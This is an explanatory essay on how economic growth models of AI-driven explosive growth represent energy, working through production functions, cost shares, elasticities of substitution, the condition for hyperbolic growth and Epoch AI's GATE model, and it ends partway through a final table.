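# How energy is represented in models of AI-driven explosive growth

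## How growth models produce an explosion, and where energy could enter

In the economics of artificial intelligence (AI), explosive growth means that gross world product, the total output of the world economy, grows by at least 30% a year. It now grows about 3% a year, doubling roughly every 23 years. At 30%, it would double in under three years. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses this threshold. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds that output must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound after a crash does not count.

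Many standard growth models predict an explosion of this kind once machines can do the work that people do. The economy invests output in machines, which then produce more output. Building machines doesn't take the decades needed to raise and train workers, so output could grow ever faster unless something else limits it. Energy is an obvious candidate, since every machine runs on it. Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even, list energy among the inputs that the economy might struggle to accumulate quickly.

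### Production functions

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs, called factors of production, into a quantity of output. Davidson lists capital (equipment and factories), labour, human capital (skills and experience) and the level of technology as the typical factors, but not energy. An input is endogenous if the model explains how it changes over time, and exogenous if the model takes its path from outside, as when a modeller plugs in a United Nations population forecast.

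Returns to scale describe how output changes when all inputs rise in the same proportion. They are constant if doubling every input doubles output, as one would expect from building a second identical factory and hiring a second identical crew. They are increasing if output more than doubles. Ideas are the usual reason for increasing returns, because one design can serve any number of factories. If capital and labour double and technology also improves by 25%, output rises to two and a half times its original level.

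The cost share of an input is the fraction of total production cost spent on it. A firm that spends $8 of every $100 on energy has an energy cost share of 8%. In a competitive economy, the cost share approximates how much output responds to a small change in the input, so 1% more energy would raise this firm's output by about 0.08%. This approximation is only good for small changes, so it is unreliable for explosive growth, which involves large ones.

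The effects of large changes depend on how easily one input replaces another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When the relative price of two inputs changes by 1%, firms change the ratio in which they use them by σ%. Suppose energy doubles in price relative to capital. With σ = 0.5, firms cut their energy use per unit of capital by only 29%, so their spending on energy rises by 41% relative to their spending on capital. With σ = 2, they cut it by 75%, and relative spending on energy halves. Inputs are called complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

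At exactly σ = 1 the price change and the quantity change cancel, and each input keeps a constant share of cost. This is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is output, A is technology, K is capital, L is labour, and α is capital's share of costs. With α = 0.3, doubling capital alone raises output by 23%.

The CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") allows any value of σ:

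Y = A·[a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If a = ½ and A, K and L all equal 1, output is also 1. Multiplying capital by 100 while holding labour fixed raises output to about 30 if σ = 2, to 10 in the Cobb-Douglas case, and to only 1.98 if σ = 0.5. In that last case, no amount of capital can raise output above 2, and the hundredfold increase raises labour's share of cost from 50% to 99%. The same arithmetic applies if energy takes labour's place in the formula.

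Technology can loosen a bottleneck by getting more output from each unit of the scarce input. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic theory, Trammell and Korinek (2023) note that capital and labour are at least weak complements today, and that rich countries have therefore kept growing by raising labour productivity, at about 2% a year. Energy-augmenting progress similarly yields more output from each unit of energy.

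Many models of automation divide production into tasks, each done by people or machines, and automation moves tasks to the machines. If the tasks are complements, the ones that are hard to improve limit total output. In a model by Aghion and colleagues (2018), growth can therefore be slow even when nearly all tasks are automated, because machines cannot do the remaining work. Energy could also be a bottleneck, even if machines could do every task.

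### How automation makes labour accumulable

A factor is accumulable if investing output can raise its stock. Capital has always been accumulable, and for most of history labour was too, because more output fed more people. Davidson uses this to explain why growth sped up over the past 10,000 years. More people had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the output supported still more people. This feedback loop ended around 1880, because families in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Output per head in the leading economies has since grown at a fairly steady 2% a year.

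AI that substitutes for workers would restore the feedback loop. Trammell and Korinek show this with the extreme case of perfect substitution, Y = A·K + B·L, where A now means the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A equals 1 and the economy invests 30% of its output, the stock of machines grows at 30% a year, less whatever wears out, and labour no longer limits growth. If the machines also get better at building machines, A rises and growth accelerates.

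Erdil and Besiroglu use dollar costs in a similar model. Output is Cobb-Douglas in capital and labour, with a labour exponent of 0.7, and labour includes AI workers that the economy can buy at a constant cost c each. Technology is constant. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if c is below about $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the fraction of output that the economy saves and invests. They calculate a cost of about $15,000 per worker from the price of computing hardware and an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. At that cost, a saving rate of 20% is enough, which is in line with past rates in Western countries.

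This model already includes energy implicitly, because the cost c of an AI worker covers electricity as well as computing hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu hold c constant however many AI workers the economy builds. Their equations, leaving out depreciation, imply that the growth rate is proportional to c^(−0.7). If more expensive electricity doubled the cost of an AI worker, 30% growth would drop to about 18%.

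### The condition for hyperbolic growth

So far technology has stood still. Semi-endogenous growth models let research improve it, but with new ideas getting harder to find, so that lasting growth needs ever more research input. Erdil and Besiroglu's version starts from

Y = A·K^β

where K now stands for everything that investment can build, AI workers included. The exponent β gives the returns to K alone: at β = 1, doubling K doubles output, and at β = 0.9 it raises output by 87%. Technology improves according to

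growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ)·I^λ

where I is investment in research. A larger φ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly as technology advances. The exponent λ captures how well extra research effort pays off when it all happens at the same time.

If the economy devotes constant fractions of output to research and to building K, could it grow at some steady rate g?

1. Investment is a constant fraction of output, so it grows at g, and in steady growth K must grow at g as well.
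2. Technology can only improve at a steady rate if the growth of research spending exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. That requires λ·g = φ × (growth rate of A), so technology grows at (λ/φ)·g.
3. By the production function, output grows at the growth rate of A plus β times the growth rate of K, which comes to (λ/φ + β)·g.

But output was assumed to grow at g. For any positive g, the two rates agree only if λ/φ + β equals 1. If the sum is below 1, growth fades because each round of investment supports less growth than the one before. If the sum exceeds 1, each round supports more, and the growth rate keeps rising. Erdil and Besiroglu show that output then follows dY/dt ∝ Y^c with c greater than 1, which is hyperbolic growth.

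The condition also explains why ordinary capital has not set off an explosion. Erdil and Besiroglu base their estimate of how hard ideas are to find on Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), whose figures for the United States imply a λ/φ of about 0.32. Capital's share of income is about a third, so the sum is roughly 0.65, well short of 1, and growth has needed a rising number of human researchers to keep going. If AI makes labour accumulable, β jumps towards 1 and the sum towards 1.32. For the sum to exceed 1, β need only exceed 0.68.

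The 0.68 threshold is uncertain because it is one minus a single estimate of λ/φ, for one country, from a period when people did the research. If λ/φ were 0.1, β would have to exceed 0.9, and even modest bottlenecks would start to matter. Erdil and Besiroglu also allow that other accounts of growth, such as those centred on institutions, deserve some weight. Still, the result does not depend on perfectly constant returns, the assumption a sceptic would probably attack first.

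Hyperbolic growth differs from fast exponential growth, though both can exceed 30% a year. If an economy grows exponentially at a continuously compounded 30% a year, its output is about 55 times larger after 13.3 years. If a hyperbolic economy with c = 1.25 starts at the same rate, its growth rate rises with output, reaching 60% once output has risen sixteenfold, and the formula gives infinite output at 13.3 years. No real economy can produce infinite output, so some limit that the formula omits must slow growth before then.

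Hyperbolic growth can also start slowly. With the same exponent but a starting growth rate of 3%, an economy would take 120 years to reach 30%, and its output would rise 10,000-fold in that time. Whether an explosion comes soon therefore depends heavily on how cheap AI workers are at the start, as well as on whether λ/φ + β exceeds 1.

### How much energy the world uses, and what it pays

Energy is an amount, measured in joules, and power is the rate at which energy is supplied or used, measured in watts (joules per second). When energy appears in a production function, it is nearly always a quantity per year, which makes it a form of power. The practical question for explosive growth is how quickly that rate can increase.

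The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts world energy supply in 2025 at 600 exajoules (1 exajoule is 10^18 joules), an average of about 19 terawatts (trillion watts). The figure covers commercially traded fuels and modern renewables, and fossil fuels make up 86% of it. About two-thirds of this energy input escapes as heat, so the useful flow is roughly 6 terawatts.

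World energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025 and has grown by an average of 1.4% a year over the past decade. At that average rate, it would take about 165 years to increase tenfold. If energy use kept pace with output growing at 30% a year, it would increase tenfold, to about 190 terawatts, in less than nine years.

Output can grow faster than energy use. According to the Energy Institute's figures, the world economy has grown 14-fold over the past 75 years while energy use has grown sixfold, so energy per unit of output has fallen by more than half. But that decline is slow compared with explosive growth. Even if engineers could eliminate all waste heat, useful energy would triple only once, and an economy growing at 30% a year would use up that gain in a little over four years.

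According to the International Energy Agency's *Strategies for Affordable and Fair Clean Energy Transitions* (2024), consumers have spent the equivalent of 8–10% of world output on energy in recent years. In 2022, when Russia's cuts to gas deliveries drove up prices, they spent $9.9 trillion, or about 10%. The agency estimates that taxes account for around 40% of this spending. Taxes transfer money without using up labour or machinery, so the cost of supplying the energy is perhaps 5–6% of output.

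The American figures are lower and show how much the share moves with prices. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) reported in *Alaska residents spent three times more on energy than Florida residents* (2025) that energy spending was 5.7% of the country's output in 2023, against a long-term average of 7.0%. Earlier EIA figures put the share at 5.6% in 2021 and 6.7% in 2022. All of these numbers predate the 2026 Hormuz crisis, which the IEA regards as the largest energy shock in history, according to Evans (2026), *IEA*, in the climate publication Carbon Brief. The share for 2026 may well be higher.

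Under Cobb-Douglas production, an energy cost share of 5–10% would be too small to stop an explosion. Suppose energy supply could never grow, energy accounted for 10% of costs, and all other inputs were accumulable. Then β would be 0.9, λ/φ + β would be 1.22, and growth would still be hyperbolic. On Erdil and Besiroglu's numbers, inputs that cannot accumulate could account for up to 32% of costs before the condition for hyperbolic growth failed.

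That reassurance depends entirely on σ = 1, which keeps energy's share constant. Trammell and Korinek point out that if a fixed input is a complement to the others, its share rises towards 100% as machinery accumulates. Energy's share could start at 5% and still pass 32% if supply lagged far enough behind, and returns to everything else would then be too weak to sustain the acceleration. We can therefore infer little from today's cost share alone. The growth result depends on σ, for which many estimates are below 1, and on how fast energy supply can grow and energy-augmenting technology can improve.

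### Four treatments of energy

Published models handle energy in four main ways, and the choice largely determines whether energy can affect the growth result at all.

- Energy absent. Output depends on technology, capital and labour, as in Y = A·K^β. Energy costs may hide inside another number, as electricity does in the cost of an AI worker, but energy never becomes scarcer as the economy grows.

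- Energy capped or fixed. The modeller sets a maximum for energy use, or puts a resource into the production function in a quantity that never changes. A cap can leave growth untouched until the economy reaches it, so its height matters, and Erdil and Besiroglu do not think physical limits rule out an explosion. A fixed resource exerts a drag from the beginning, with a strength that depends on its cost share and on σ.

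- Energy as a complement. Energy enters a CES function with σ below 1, and its supply grows along a path that the modeller chooses. Growth can then run ahead of energy for a while, but the gap raises energy's cost share, and in the long run output can grow no faster than energy supply plus energy-augmenting progress.

- Energy produced inside the model. This is endogenous energy supply: the labour, capital, energy or machines that the economy devotes to producing energy determine how much it gets. Energy becomes accumulable, at least in part, since output can pay for solar panels and reactors just as it pays for AI workers. Producing energy also uses energy. The usual measure of this is the energy return on energy invested (EROI), the energy gained per unit of energy spent on obtaining it. At an EROI of 10, a tenth of gross output goes back into the energy sector and nine-tenths is left for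 everything else; at an EROI of 2, only half is left. How fast such an economy can grow depends partly on how long a power plant takes to build and to pay back the energy that went into it.

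## Models that leave energy out, and what the omission assumes

Most of the best-known models of AI and growth leave energy out. They can still predict growth correctly if the economy can always get more energy at the same cost per unit. Leaving energy out therefore amounts to assuming that the energy industry could expand tenfold or a hundredfold, if needed, without its unit costs rising.

### The factors in each model

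An early example is Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, output grows at 4.3% a year before machines take over most jobs. Afterwards it grows at something like the rate at which computing capacity improves, which Hanson put at 40% a year. Trammell and Korinek present a model inspired by Hanson's:

Y = A·(zK)^α·(L + θ(1 − z)K)^(1−α)

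Here z is the share of capital that is ordinary equipment, and the rest is robots. A robot that replaces one worker costs 1/θ units of output. Firms start building robots once wages have risen enough to make robots profitable, and from then on people and robots are perfect substitutes at the margin.

Aghion and colleagues model production as a set of tasks instead. In Trammell and Korinek's version, either capital or labour can do a fraction b of the tasks, and only labour can do the rest. When b reaches 1 and machines do everything, the production function becomes Y = K. Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), fit a similar function to economic data and study what happens to wages as b rises to 1. William Nordhaus, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), studies the case where capital and labour are substitutes in a CES function.

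In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) also model output as a combination of tasks. Each task uses capital or labour, whichever is cheaper. New ideas make both more productive, but they raise the productivity of capital much faster than that of labour. The economy divides its output between consumption, investment and research.

Two other recent works focus on AI research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, covers the case where AI does research as well as people do. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Ord, examines when the same feedback loop could make AI capabilities grow without limit in a finite time.

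The table lists the factors in each model. The entries for Hanson, Nordhaus, Aghion and colleagues, and Korinek and Suh follow Trammell and Korinek's restatements. These simplify some of the models, so the original papers may include more about energy.

| Model | Factors | Is energy a factor? | Remarks on energy or resources, or where energy costs would fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Equipment, people, robots | Not in the restatement | Trammell and Korinek follow him in using a Cobb-Douglas function for a fixed natural resource |
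| Aghion and colleagues | Capital and labour, by task | Not in the restatement | Energy costs would fall under capital |
| Nordhaus | Capital and labour | Not in the restatement | Energy costs would fall under capital |
| Korinek and Suh | Capital and labour, by task | Not in the restatement | Energy costs would fall under capital |
| Davidson (2021) | Capital, labour, human capital, technology | Not among his typical factors | Energy costs would fall under capital |
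| Trammell and Korinek | Capital and labour, plus a fixed factor in one version | No | Humanity uses energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Technology, capital, and labour that includes AI workers | No | Electricity is part of the cost of an AI worker, and energy is a possible bottleneck |
| Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek | For AI research: computing power and software efficiency | Not in Ord's account | Energy costs would fall under computing power |
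| Jones and Tonetti | Capital and labour, by task | No | No remark |
| Ord | Computing power and software efficiency, with no function for economic output | No | The solar system has only one star to draw on |

Leaving energy out is common enough that Lemoine, an economist who has modelled energy production himself, remarks that the literature on robots ignores energy. There are exceptions, such as GATE, a model from the research organisation Epoch AI in which energy is limited.

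It is most surprising in Jones and Tonetti's model, because their main subject is bottlenecks, which they call weak links. They set σ between tasks at 0.5, so the tasks are complements. Suppose AI makes some tasks infinitely productive, and those tasks now account for a share s of GDP. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would add only about 2% to output. If all cognitive work makes up a third of GDP, infinite productivity in it would add 50%.

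Human labour is the weak link in all of their scenarios. If machines eventually take over every task, nothing scarce remains in the model and growth explodes. The same formula can treat energy as the weak link instead. If energy accounts for 6% of GDP, its quantity never changes, and everything else becomes infinitely productive, output can never exceed 1/0.06, or about 17 times its present level. An economy growing at 30% a year would expand that much in eleven years.

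In Jones and Tonetti's own forecasts, growth accelerates much more slowly. Their baseline has output per person 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher in 2060. By a rough calculation with their parameters, output would become infinite in 178 years. These numbers are preliminary, partly because ChatGPT supplied the estimates of how many tasks machines have taken over. Still, if growth is anywhere near this slow, the energy industry has decades to expand, so leaving energy out matters much less than in a model where output rises tenfold in nine years.

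### Energy inside the price of a machine

Erdil and Besiroglu do count energy, as part of what an AI worker costs. They start with Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that costs about $30,000, and add another $30,000 for the energy to run it for three years. At the 40% utilisation they assume, the chip performs 1.6 × 10^15 operations a second, compared with an estimated 10^15 for the human brain. One AI worker therefore needs five-eighths of a chip, which costs $37,500 over three years. That is $12,500 a year, or $15,000 with their rounding.

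The $30,000 energy allowance is very generous. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, it would pay for more than 11 kilowatts running continuously for three years, while Nvidia rates the chip at 0.7 kilowatts. Even at 1.5 kilowatts, to include cooling and the rest of the server, the bill would be about $4,000. On Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the cost of an AI worker would double if the price of electricity tripled. With a $4,000 bill, the price would have to rise more than ninefold to double the cost.

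But electricity will matter more if hardware gets cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that hardware could become ten to a hundred times more cost-effective over 10 to 20 years. If the chip became ten times cheaper and the electricity bill stayed at $4,000, the combined cost would fall only about fivefold, from $34,000 to $7,000, and electricity's share would rise from 12% to 57%. For AI workers to keep getting cheaper, chips must do more work per unit of energy as well as per dollar.

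Combining the two costs in one number causes another problem, because firms buy a chip once but pay for electricity as long as it runs. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation for the growth of the AI workforce, the cost c is a one-off price for adding a worker, but their figure of $15,000 covers only one year of work. Buying the hardware and prepaying three years of electricity would cost $37,500 per worker. At that price, under their formula, the economy would have to save 38% of its output, rather than 20%, to reach 30% growth. That is a far more demanding condition, though East Asian economies have saved that much.

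In the more abstract models, energy costs affect a parameter. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest model, that parameter is A, the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If every new machine also needs a little generating capacity, the machines have to build that too, which lowers A. In the model inspired by Hanson, more expensive energy would raise the price of a robot, 1/θ, so firms would wait for higher wages before building any.

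A modeller can choose A or θ to reflect today's energy costs, but neither parameter depends on the number of machines already running. Running a billion robots might raise the price of electricity, but θ would not change. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that their cost estimate similarly ignores the effect of demand on the price of computing. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robot bodies, and a welding robot costs around $100,000.

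### Energy as an intermediate good

Models of GDP have a better reason to leave energy out. GDP counts final goods, and businesses use most energy to make other things.

Suppose a factory sells $100 of goods to households and pays a power company $6 for electricity. Total sales are $106, but GDP is $100, because the price of the goods already covers the electricity. Statisticians get the same total by adding up each firm's value added, which is its sales minus its purchases from other firms. If neither firm buys anything else, value added is $94 at the factory and $6 at the power company. The electricity is an intermediate good, one that firms use up in producing something else. Electricity that households buy is a final good, so it counts towards GDP directly.

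A production function for GDP can leave out energy because capital (K) already includes power stations and labour (L) includes their staff. The economy uses some of its capital and labour to produce energy, and uses the rest, together with that energy, to produce goods. If both steps have constant returns to scale, the whole process does too, so doubling all capital and labour doubles output.

The assumption behind leaving energy out fails if the energy industry depends on something that investment cannot double, such as oil fields, river valleys or land near cities. As the best sites run out, each additional unit of energy requires more machinery and labour, leaving less to make everything else. This would appear in the accounts as a fall in productivity, with nothing to show that energy was the cause.

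Jones and Tonetti's data show how energy can be left out. For several industries, they use KLEMS accounts, short for capital (K), labour, energy, materials and services. But they measure productivity in terms of value added, which excludes the last three. Alwyn Young (2025), whose work they build on, instead uses gross output and includes intermediate goods as a third input.

Models that leave energy out also count income from scarce resources as capital income. Jones and Tonetti divide all income between capital and labour, which have received about 35% and 65% of it since 1950. This groups an oil company's profit from an unusually good field with the return on a machine that any investor could copy. The resulting error is small for now, since Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to natural resources below 5% and not noticeably rising. But the growth models treat all capital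 as accumulable, so they would not capture a rise in that share if explosive growth caused one.

### When the omission is harmless

A short calculation shows how much error the omission can cause. Suppose machines do all the work, so that gross output is A·K. Each unit of gross output requires e units of energy, and supplying a unit of energy uses up p units of output. Energy then takes a fraction p·e of everything the economy makes, leaving

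net output = (1 − p·e)·A·K

If the economy invests a share s of net output and machines never wear out, capital and output both grow at the rate s·A·(1 − p·e).

If A = 1 and s = 30%, a model that ignores energy gives growth of 30% a year. If p·e is 0.06, close to the current cost of the world's energy supply as a share of output, growth is 28.2%. Output then takes 9.3 years to rise tenfold instead of 8.8, and a saving rate of 32% would restore 30% growth. This calculation overstates the error if the modeller estimates A from GDP figures, because GDP already excludes the energy that firms use up. The estimate is then of (1 − p·e)·A, so the modeller doesn't need to subtract energy again.

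Growth would continue even if energy cost much more, as long as the cost stayed constant. If energy took half of gross output, growth would be 15% a year before allowing for wear and tear. With wear and tear included, growth continues whenever s·A·(1 − p·e) exceeds the rate at which machines wear out.

The result changes if energy gets more expensive as the economy expands. Let x be gross output relative to today's, and let the cost of energy per unit rise with scale, so that

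p·e = 0.06·x^η

With η = 0.5, for example, a tenfold expansion makes each unit of energy 3.2 times as costly. Net output is proportional to x·(1 − 0.06·x^η), and with A = 1 its growth rate works out as

s·[1 − (1 + η)·0.06·x^η]

The factor 1 + η appears because extra production raises energy spending in two ways. The economy needs more energy, and the average cost of all the energy it uses rises.

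| η | Rise in unit energy cost per tenfold expansion | Growth at today's scale | Growth at 10 times today's scale | Growth at 100 times today's scale | Highest possible net output, relative to today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 28.2% | 28.2% | 28.2% | no limit |
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 27.8% | 26.0% | 22.9% | about 6,700 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 27.3% | 21.5% | 3.0% | about 44 times |
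| 1 | 10 times | 26.4% | growth has ended | growth has ended | about 4.4 times |

At today's scale, all four economies grow at 26–28% a year, so we could learn little from early growth about which one we were in. With η = 0.25, energy slows growth only slightly, even after a hundredfold expansion. With η = 0.5, growth is still strong at ten times today's scale but has almost stopped at a hundred times. Net output peaks when energy takes two-thirds of gross output, because any further expansion would add more to energy costs than to gross output.

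The exponent could also be negative, because manufacturers usually learn to make equipment more cheaply as they make more of it. If that effect dominated, energy would become a smaller burden with scale. Energy-augmenting progress also reduces the burden by lowering e. Leaving energy out is harmless as long as efficiency improves at least as fast as p rises.

The calculation treats p as the machinery, labour and materials used up in supplying energy, which can differ greatly from the market price. If energy is expensive only because buyers are competing for a fixed supply, the extra money goes to the owners of that supply, who can invest it. The shortage of energy then limits growth, and no amount of spending in this formula represents that shortage.

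In the formula, energy also becomes available as soon as the economy pays for it. With e constant, growth of 28% a year requires energy supply to grow by 28% a year, compared with 1.4% over the past decade. Erdil and Besiroglu find that their result still holds, with slightly lower growth, when new AI workers arrive a few years after the investment. That is some reassurance about construction times, but they model a general investment delay and do not represent the energy industry separately. The fastest expansion they cite as a precedent is China's, which sustained around 10% a year and peaked at 15%.

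### Growth from software alone

Leaving energy out of a model is easiest to defend when only the quality of AI software is growing. AI systems that do AI research could find ways to run the same systems with less computation. The same chips could then run more AI researchers, who would find further improvements.

Ord sets out the mathematics, drawing on Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek. Write C for the computing power devoted to research and S for the efficiency of the software, so that the amount of AI labour is C·S. In a semi-endogenous growth model, with φ for how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ for the payoff to extra research effort,

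growth rate of S ∝ S^(−φ)·(C·S)^λ = C^λ·S^(λ−φ)

If λ exceeds φ, growth in S accelerates even though C never changes. For the American economy as a whole, λ/φ is about a third, but the ratio may be higher for software. Trammell and Korinek report an estimate by Eth and Davidson that the computation needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown more slowly than this efficiency has, which implies a λ/φ above 1.

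Energy use depends on C. A fixed set of chips running at full capacity draws the same power whatever the software, so each doubling of S halves the energy per AI researcher. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the brain. At roughly one kilowatt each, these researchers would need 10 gigawatts, or about 0.05% of world energy supply. If the software became a thousand times more efficient, the same 10 gigawatts would run 10 billion researchers at about one watt each, compared with around 20 watts for a human brain.

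Such gains must end somewhere, and Ord lists several possible limits, including the best that any algorithm could do on a given type of chip. He also argues that growth towards infinity in finite time is harder to achieve than the equation suggests, because the time for one round of improvement, which he calls the generation time, would have to shrink towards zero. If every round takes at least some minimum time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot become infinite by any particular date. Of the limits he lists, the one most directly related to energy is that the solar system has only one star. That limit is remote, so leaving energy out of a software-only model seems reasonable.

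In practice, AI companies would probably keep buying chips. According to Trammell and Korinek, the computing capacity of Nvidia's installed chips has doubled about every ten months for the past six years. If that pace continued and chips became no more energy-efficient, the initial 10 gigawatts would grow to a terawatt, about a twentieth of the world's current energy use, in five and a half years. More efficient chips would slow the increase, but growth would no longer be software-only, because C would be rising too.

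Even if research becomes cheap, economic output also depends on physical work, which takes energy. Jones and Tonetti's 50% gain from perfect automation of cognitive work assumes that the economy does no more of its other tasks than before, so the gain would need little extra energy beyond what the computers use. To raise output tenfold, the economy would have to do far more manufacturing, construction and transport, or find much better ways of doing them. AI researchers could help with both, and might also design machines that use less energy. But a robot that lifts and carries needs power however good its software is. If 10 billion robots each drew 500 watts on average, they would need 5 terawatts, nearly as much as all the useful energy the world gets today, before counting the energy to build them.

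## Energy as a ceiling or a fixed resource

GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) is one of the few models of AI and growth that put any limit on energy. Epoch AI described it in *GATE* (2025) and released an online version with assumptions anyone can change. According to Epoch AI's documentation, Erdil started the project and Besiroglu coordinated it.

In GATE, investment buys computer chips and pays for research into better chips and software. More computing power lets AI do a larger fraction of the tasks that people do, and lets the economy run more AI systems at once. Output rises, and some of the extra output pays for more chips. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and the various kinds of investment so as to make people as well off as possible over time. The production function is

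Y = A·T^(1−α−μ)·K^α·F^μ

T combines all labour tasks, whether people or AI systems do them. The tasks are complements, with a default σ of about 0.6. K is physical capital other than chips, F is a natural resource in fixed supply, and A is constant.

Energy affects this economy through a ceiling on computation, a limit on how cheap computation can become, and an optional fixed factor, F.

### The ceiling on computation

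Computers turn the electricity they use into heat, and the Earth can only shed so much extra heat without warming up. GATE therefore distinguishes the computing power that the economy owns, Q, from the amount it can use:

usable computing power = Q/(Q/C_L + 1)

Q and C_L are both measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) per year, and C_L is the ceiling. Nearly all of Q is usable while it is far below C_L, but only half is usable when Q equals C_L. Each additional chip adds less usable computation than the one before, and the usable amount never quite reaches C_L.

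The default for C_L is 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year. Epoch AI's researchers get this figure by multiplying an estimate of the most computation that chips of the present type could ever do per joule, about 4 × 10^15 FLOP, by 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a year, about 5 × 10^22 joules. That energy averages about 1,600 terawatts over the year, more than 80 times the world's present energy supply.

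This ceiling is too high to matter for decades. The simulations start with about 10^28 FLOP a year available for running AI, which is one 20-billionth of C_L. Even if computing power kept doubling every ten months, it would take nearly 30 years to reach C_L. By default, an AI system needs 10^24 FLOP a year to match one person at the hardest tasks. Even if software never improved, the ceiling would therefore allow 200 trillion of these "digital workers", compared with a human labour force of 3.6 billion.

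The ceiling is also looser than it looks. C_L is an amount of computation that doesn't depend on how much energy the chips use, so it keeps energy use within 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth only if chips have already reached their maximum efficiency. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, based on the performance *GATE* gives for it and its power rating of 0.7 kilowatts. At that efficiency, 1,600 terawatts could power only 7 × 10^34 FLOP a year. GATE allows nearly 3,000 times as much, which would take far more energy than all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Part of the discrepancy comes from precision, because the maximum of 4 × 10^15 FLOP per joule is for 4-bit numbers. An appendix puts it at about 3 × 10^14 for the 16-bit numbers behind the H100 figure.

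Users can set the ceiling anywhere from 8.6 × 10^34 to 5 × 10^41 FLOP a year. The lowest value is what computing could reach if it used as much energy as the whole world uses today, with chips well below the estimated maximum efficiency. Even that would be enough to run 86 billion digital workers, or 24 for every human worker.

None of this restricts energy use outside computing. Robots, factories and vehicles are part of K, which the planner can expand without having to supply energy to run them.

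### Electricity at a cent per kilowatt-hour

GATE also limits how much computing power a dollar of hardware can buy. A dollar now buys about 10^18 FLOP a year, and the default maximum is 10^23. For this maximum, GATE assumes that the price of electricity falls from $0.10 to $0.01 per kilowatt-hour. A dollar would then buy 3.6 × 10^8 joules, enough for roughly 10^24 FLOP at the highest possible efficiency, or 10^23 a year when spread over ten years.

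If electricity stayed at $0.10, the maximum would be ten times lower, but this would make little difference for a long time. In GATE, the speed of hardware progress is proportional to the fraction of the distance to the maximum that remains, measured in powers of ten. Once hardware is 100 times more cost-effective than today, it has covered two of the five powers of ten possible with cheap electricity, and progress continues at 60% of the speed it would have without a limit. With electricity at $0.10, it has covered two of four, and the speed is 50%.

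The price does not depend on how many chips the economy runs. The planner spends output on consumption, chips, research and other capital, but not on electricity. Epoch AI's researchers list electricity provision among the constraints they would like to add, because it could slow the expansion of computing.

### Growth with the fixed factor switched off

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in the model's default runs can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% once AI has automated roughly 50–70%. In these runs, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output.

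Potlogea and Ho added three assumptions to the model to see what might limit growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation will go, and workers who lose their tasks to machines cannot move to other tasks. With all three in place, growth is still 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

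None of these drags involves energy or natural resources. The exponent μ, which measures how strongly output depends on the fixed factor F, can range from 0 to 0.3, but its default is 0, which removes F from the production function. The simulations are good evidence that bottlenecks between tasks need not prevent explosive growth in a model like this, but they provide almost no evidence about scarce resources. Epoch AI warns that the model is better for studying broad patterns than for precise numbers, and that its solutions can contain optimisation errors.

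### What a fixed factor does to growth

We can work out what a positive μ would do without running the model. Suppose AI can do every task, and chips and software have stopped improving. The economy can then expand both T and K by investing, so we can combine them into a single stock, X:

Y = A·X^(1−μ)·F^μ

1. Doubling X less than doubles output, because F stays the same.
2. Output per unit of X is therefore proportional to X^(−μ), which falls as X grows.
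3. If the economy invests a constant fraction of output and nothing wears out, the growth rate of X is proportional to output per unit of X. The growth rate therefore falls in proportion to X^(−μ) as well.

Any μ above zero makes growth fade. How quickly it fades depends very strongly on μ. The table below shows this for an economy that starts growing at 60% a year, continuously compounded.

Research cannot raise A in GATE, and the result would change if it could. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, growth in a semi-endogenous model is hyperbolic if λ/φ + β exceeds 1. Here β is 1 − μ, so growth would be hyperbolic if μ were below λ/φ, which is about 0.32 on the American estimate. Every value of μ that GATE's users can choose is below this threshold. The threshold is derived from Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, and Epoch AI does not report it as a result of GATE.

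The last column of the table uses Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for how fast growth accelerates, with λ set to 1.

| μ | Constant technology: rise in output before growth slows from 60% to 30% | Constant technology: years this takes | Technology improved by research: rise in output before the growth rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | growth never slows | – | 17 times |
| 0.05 | 520,000 times | 32 | 26 times |
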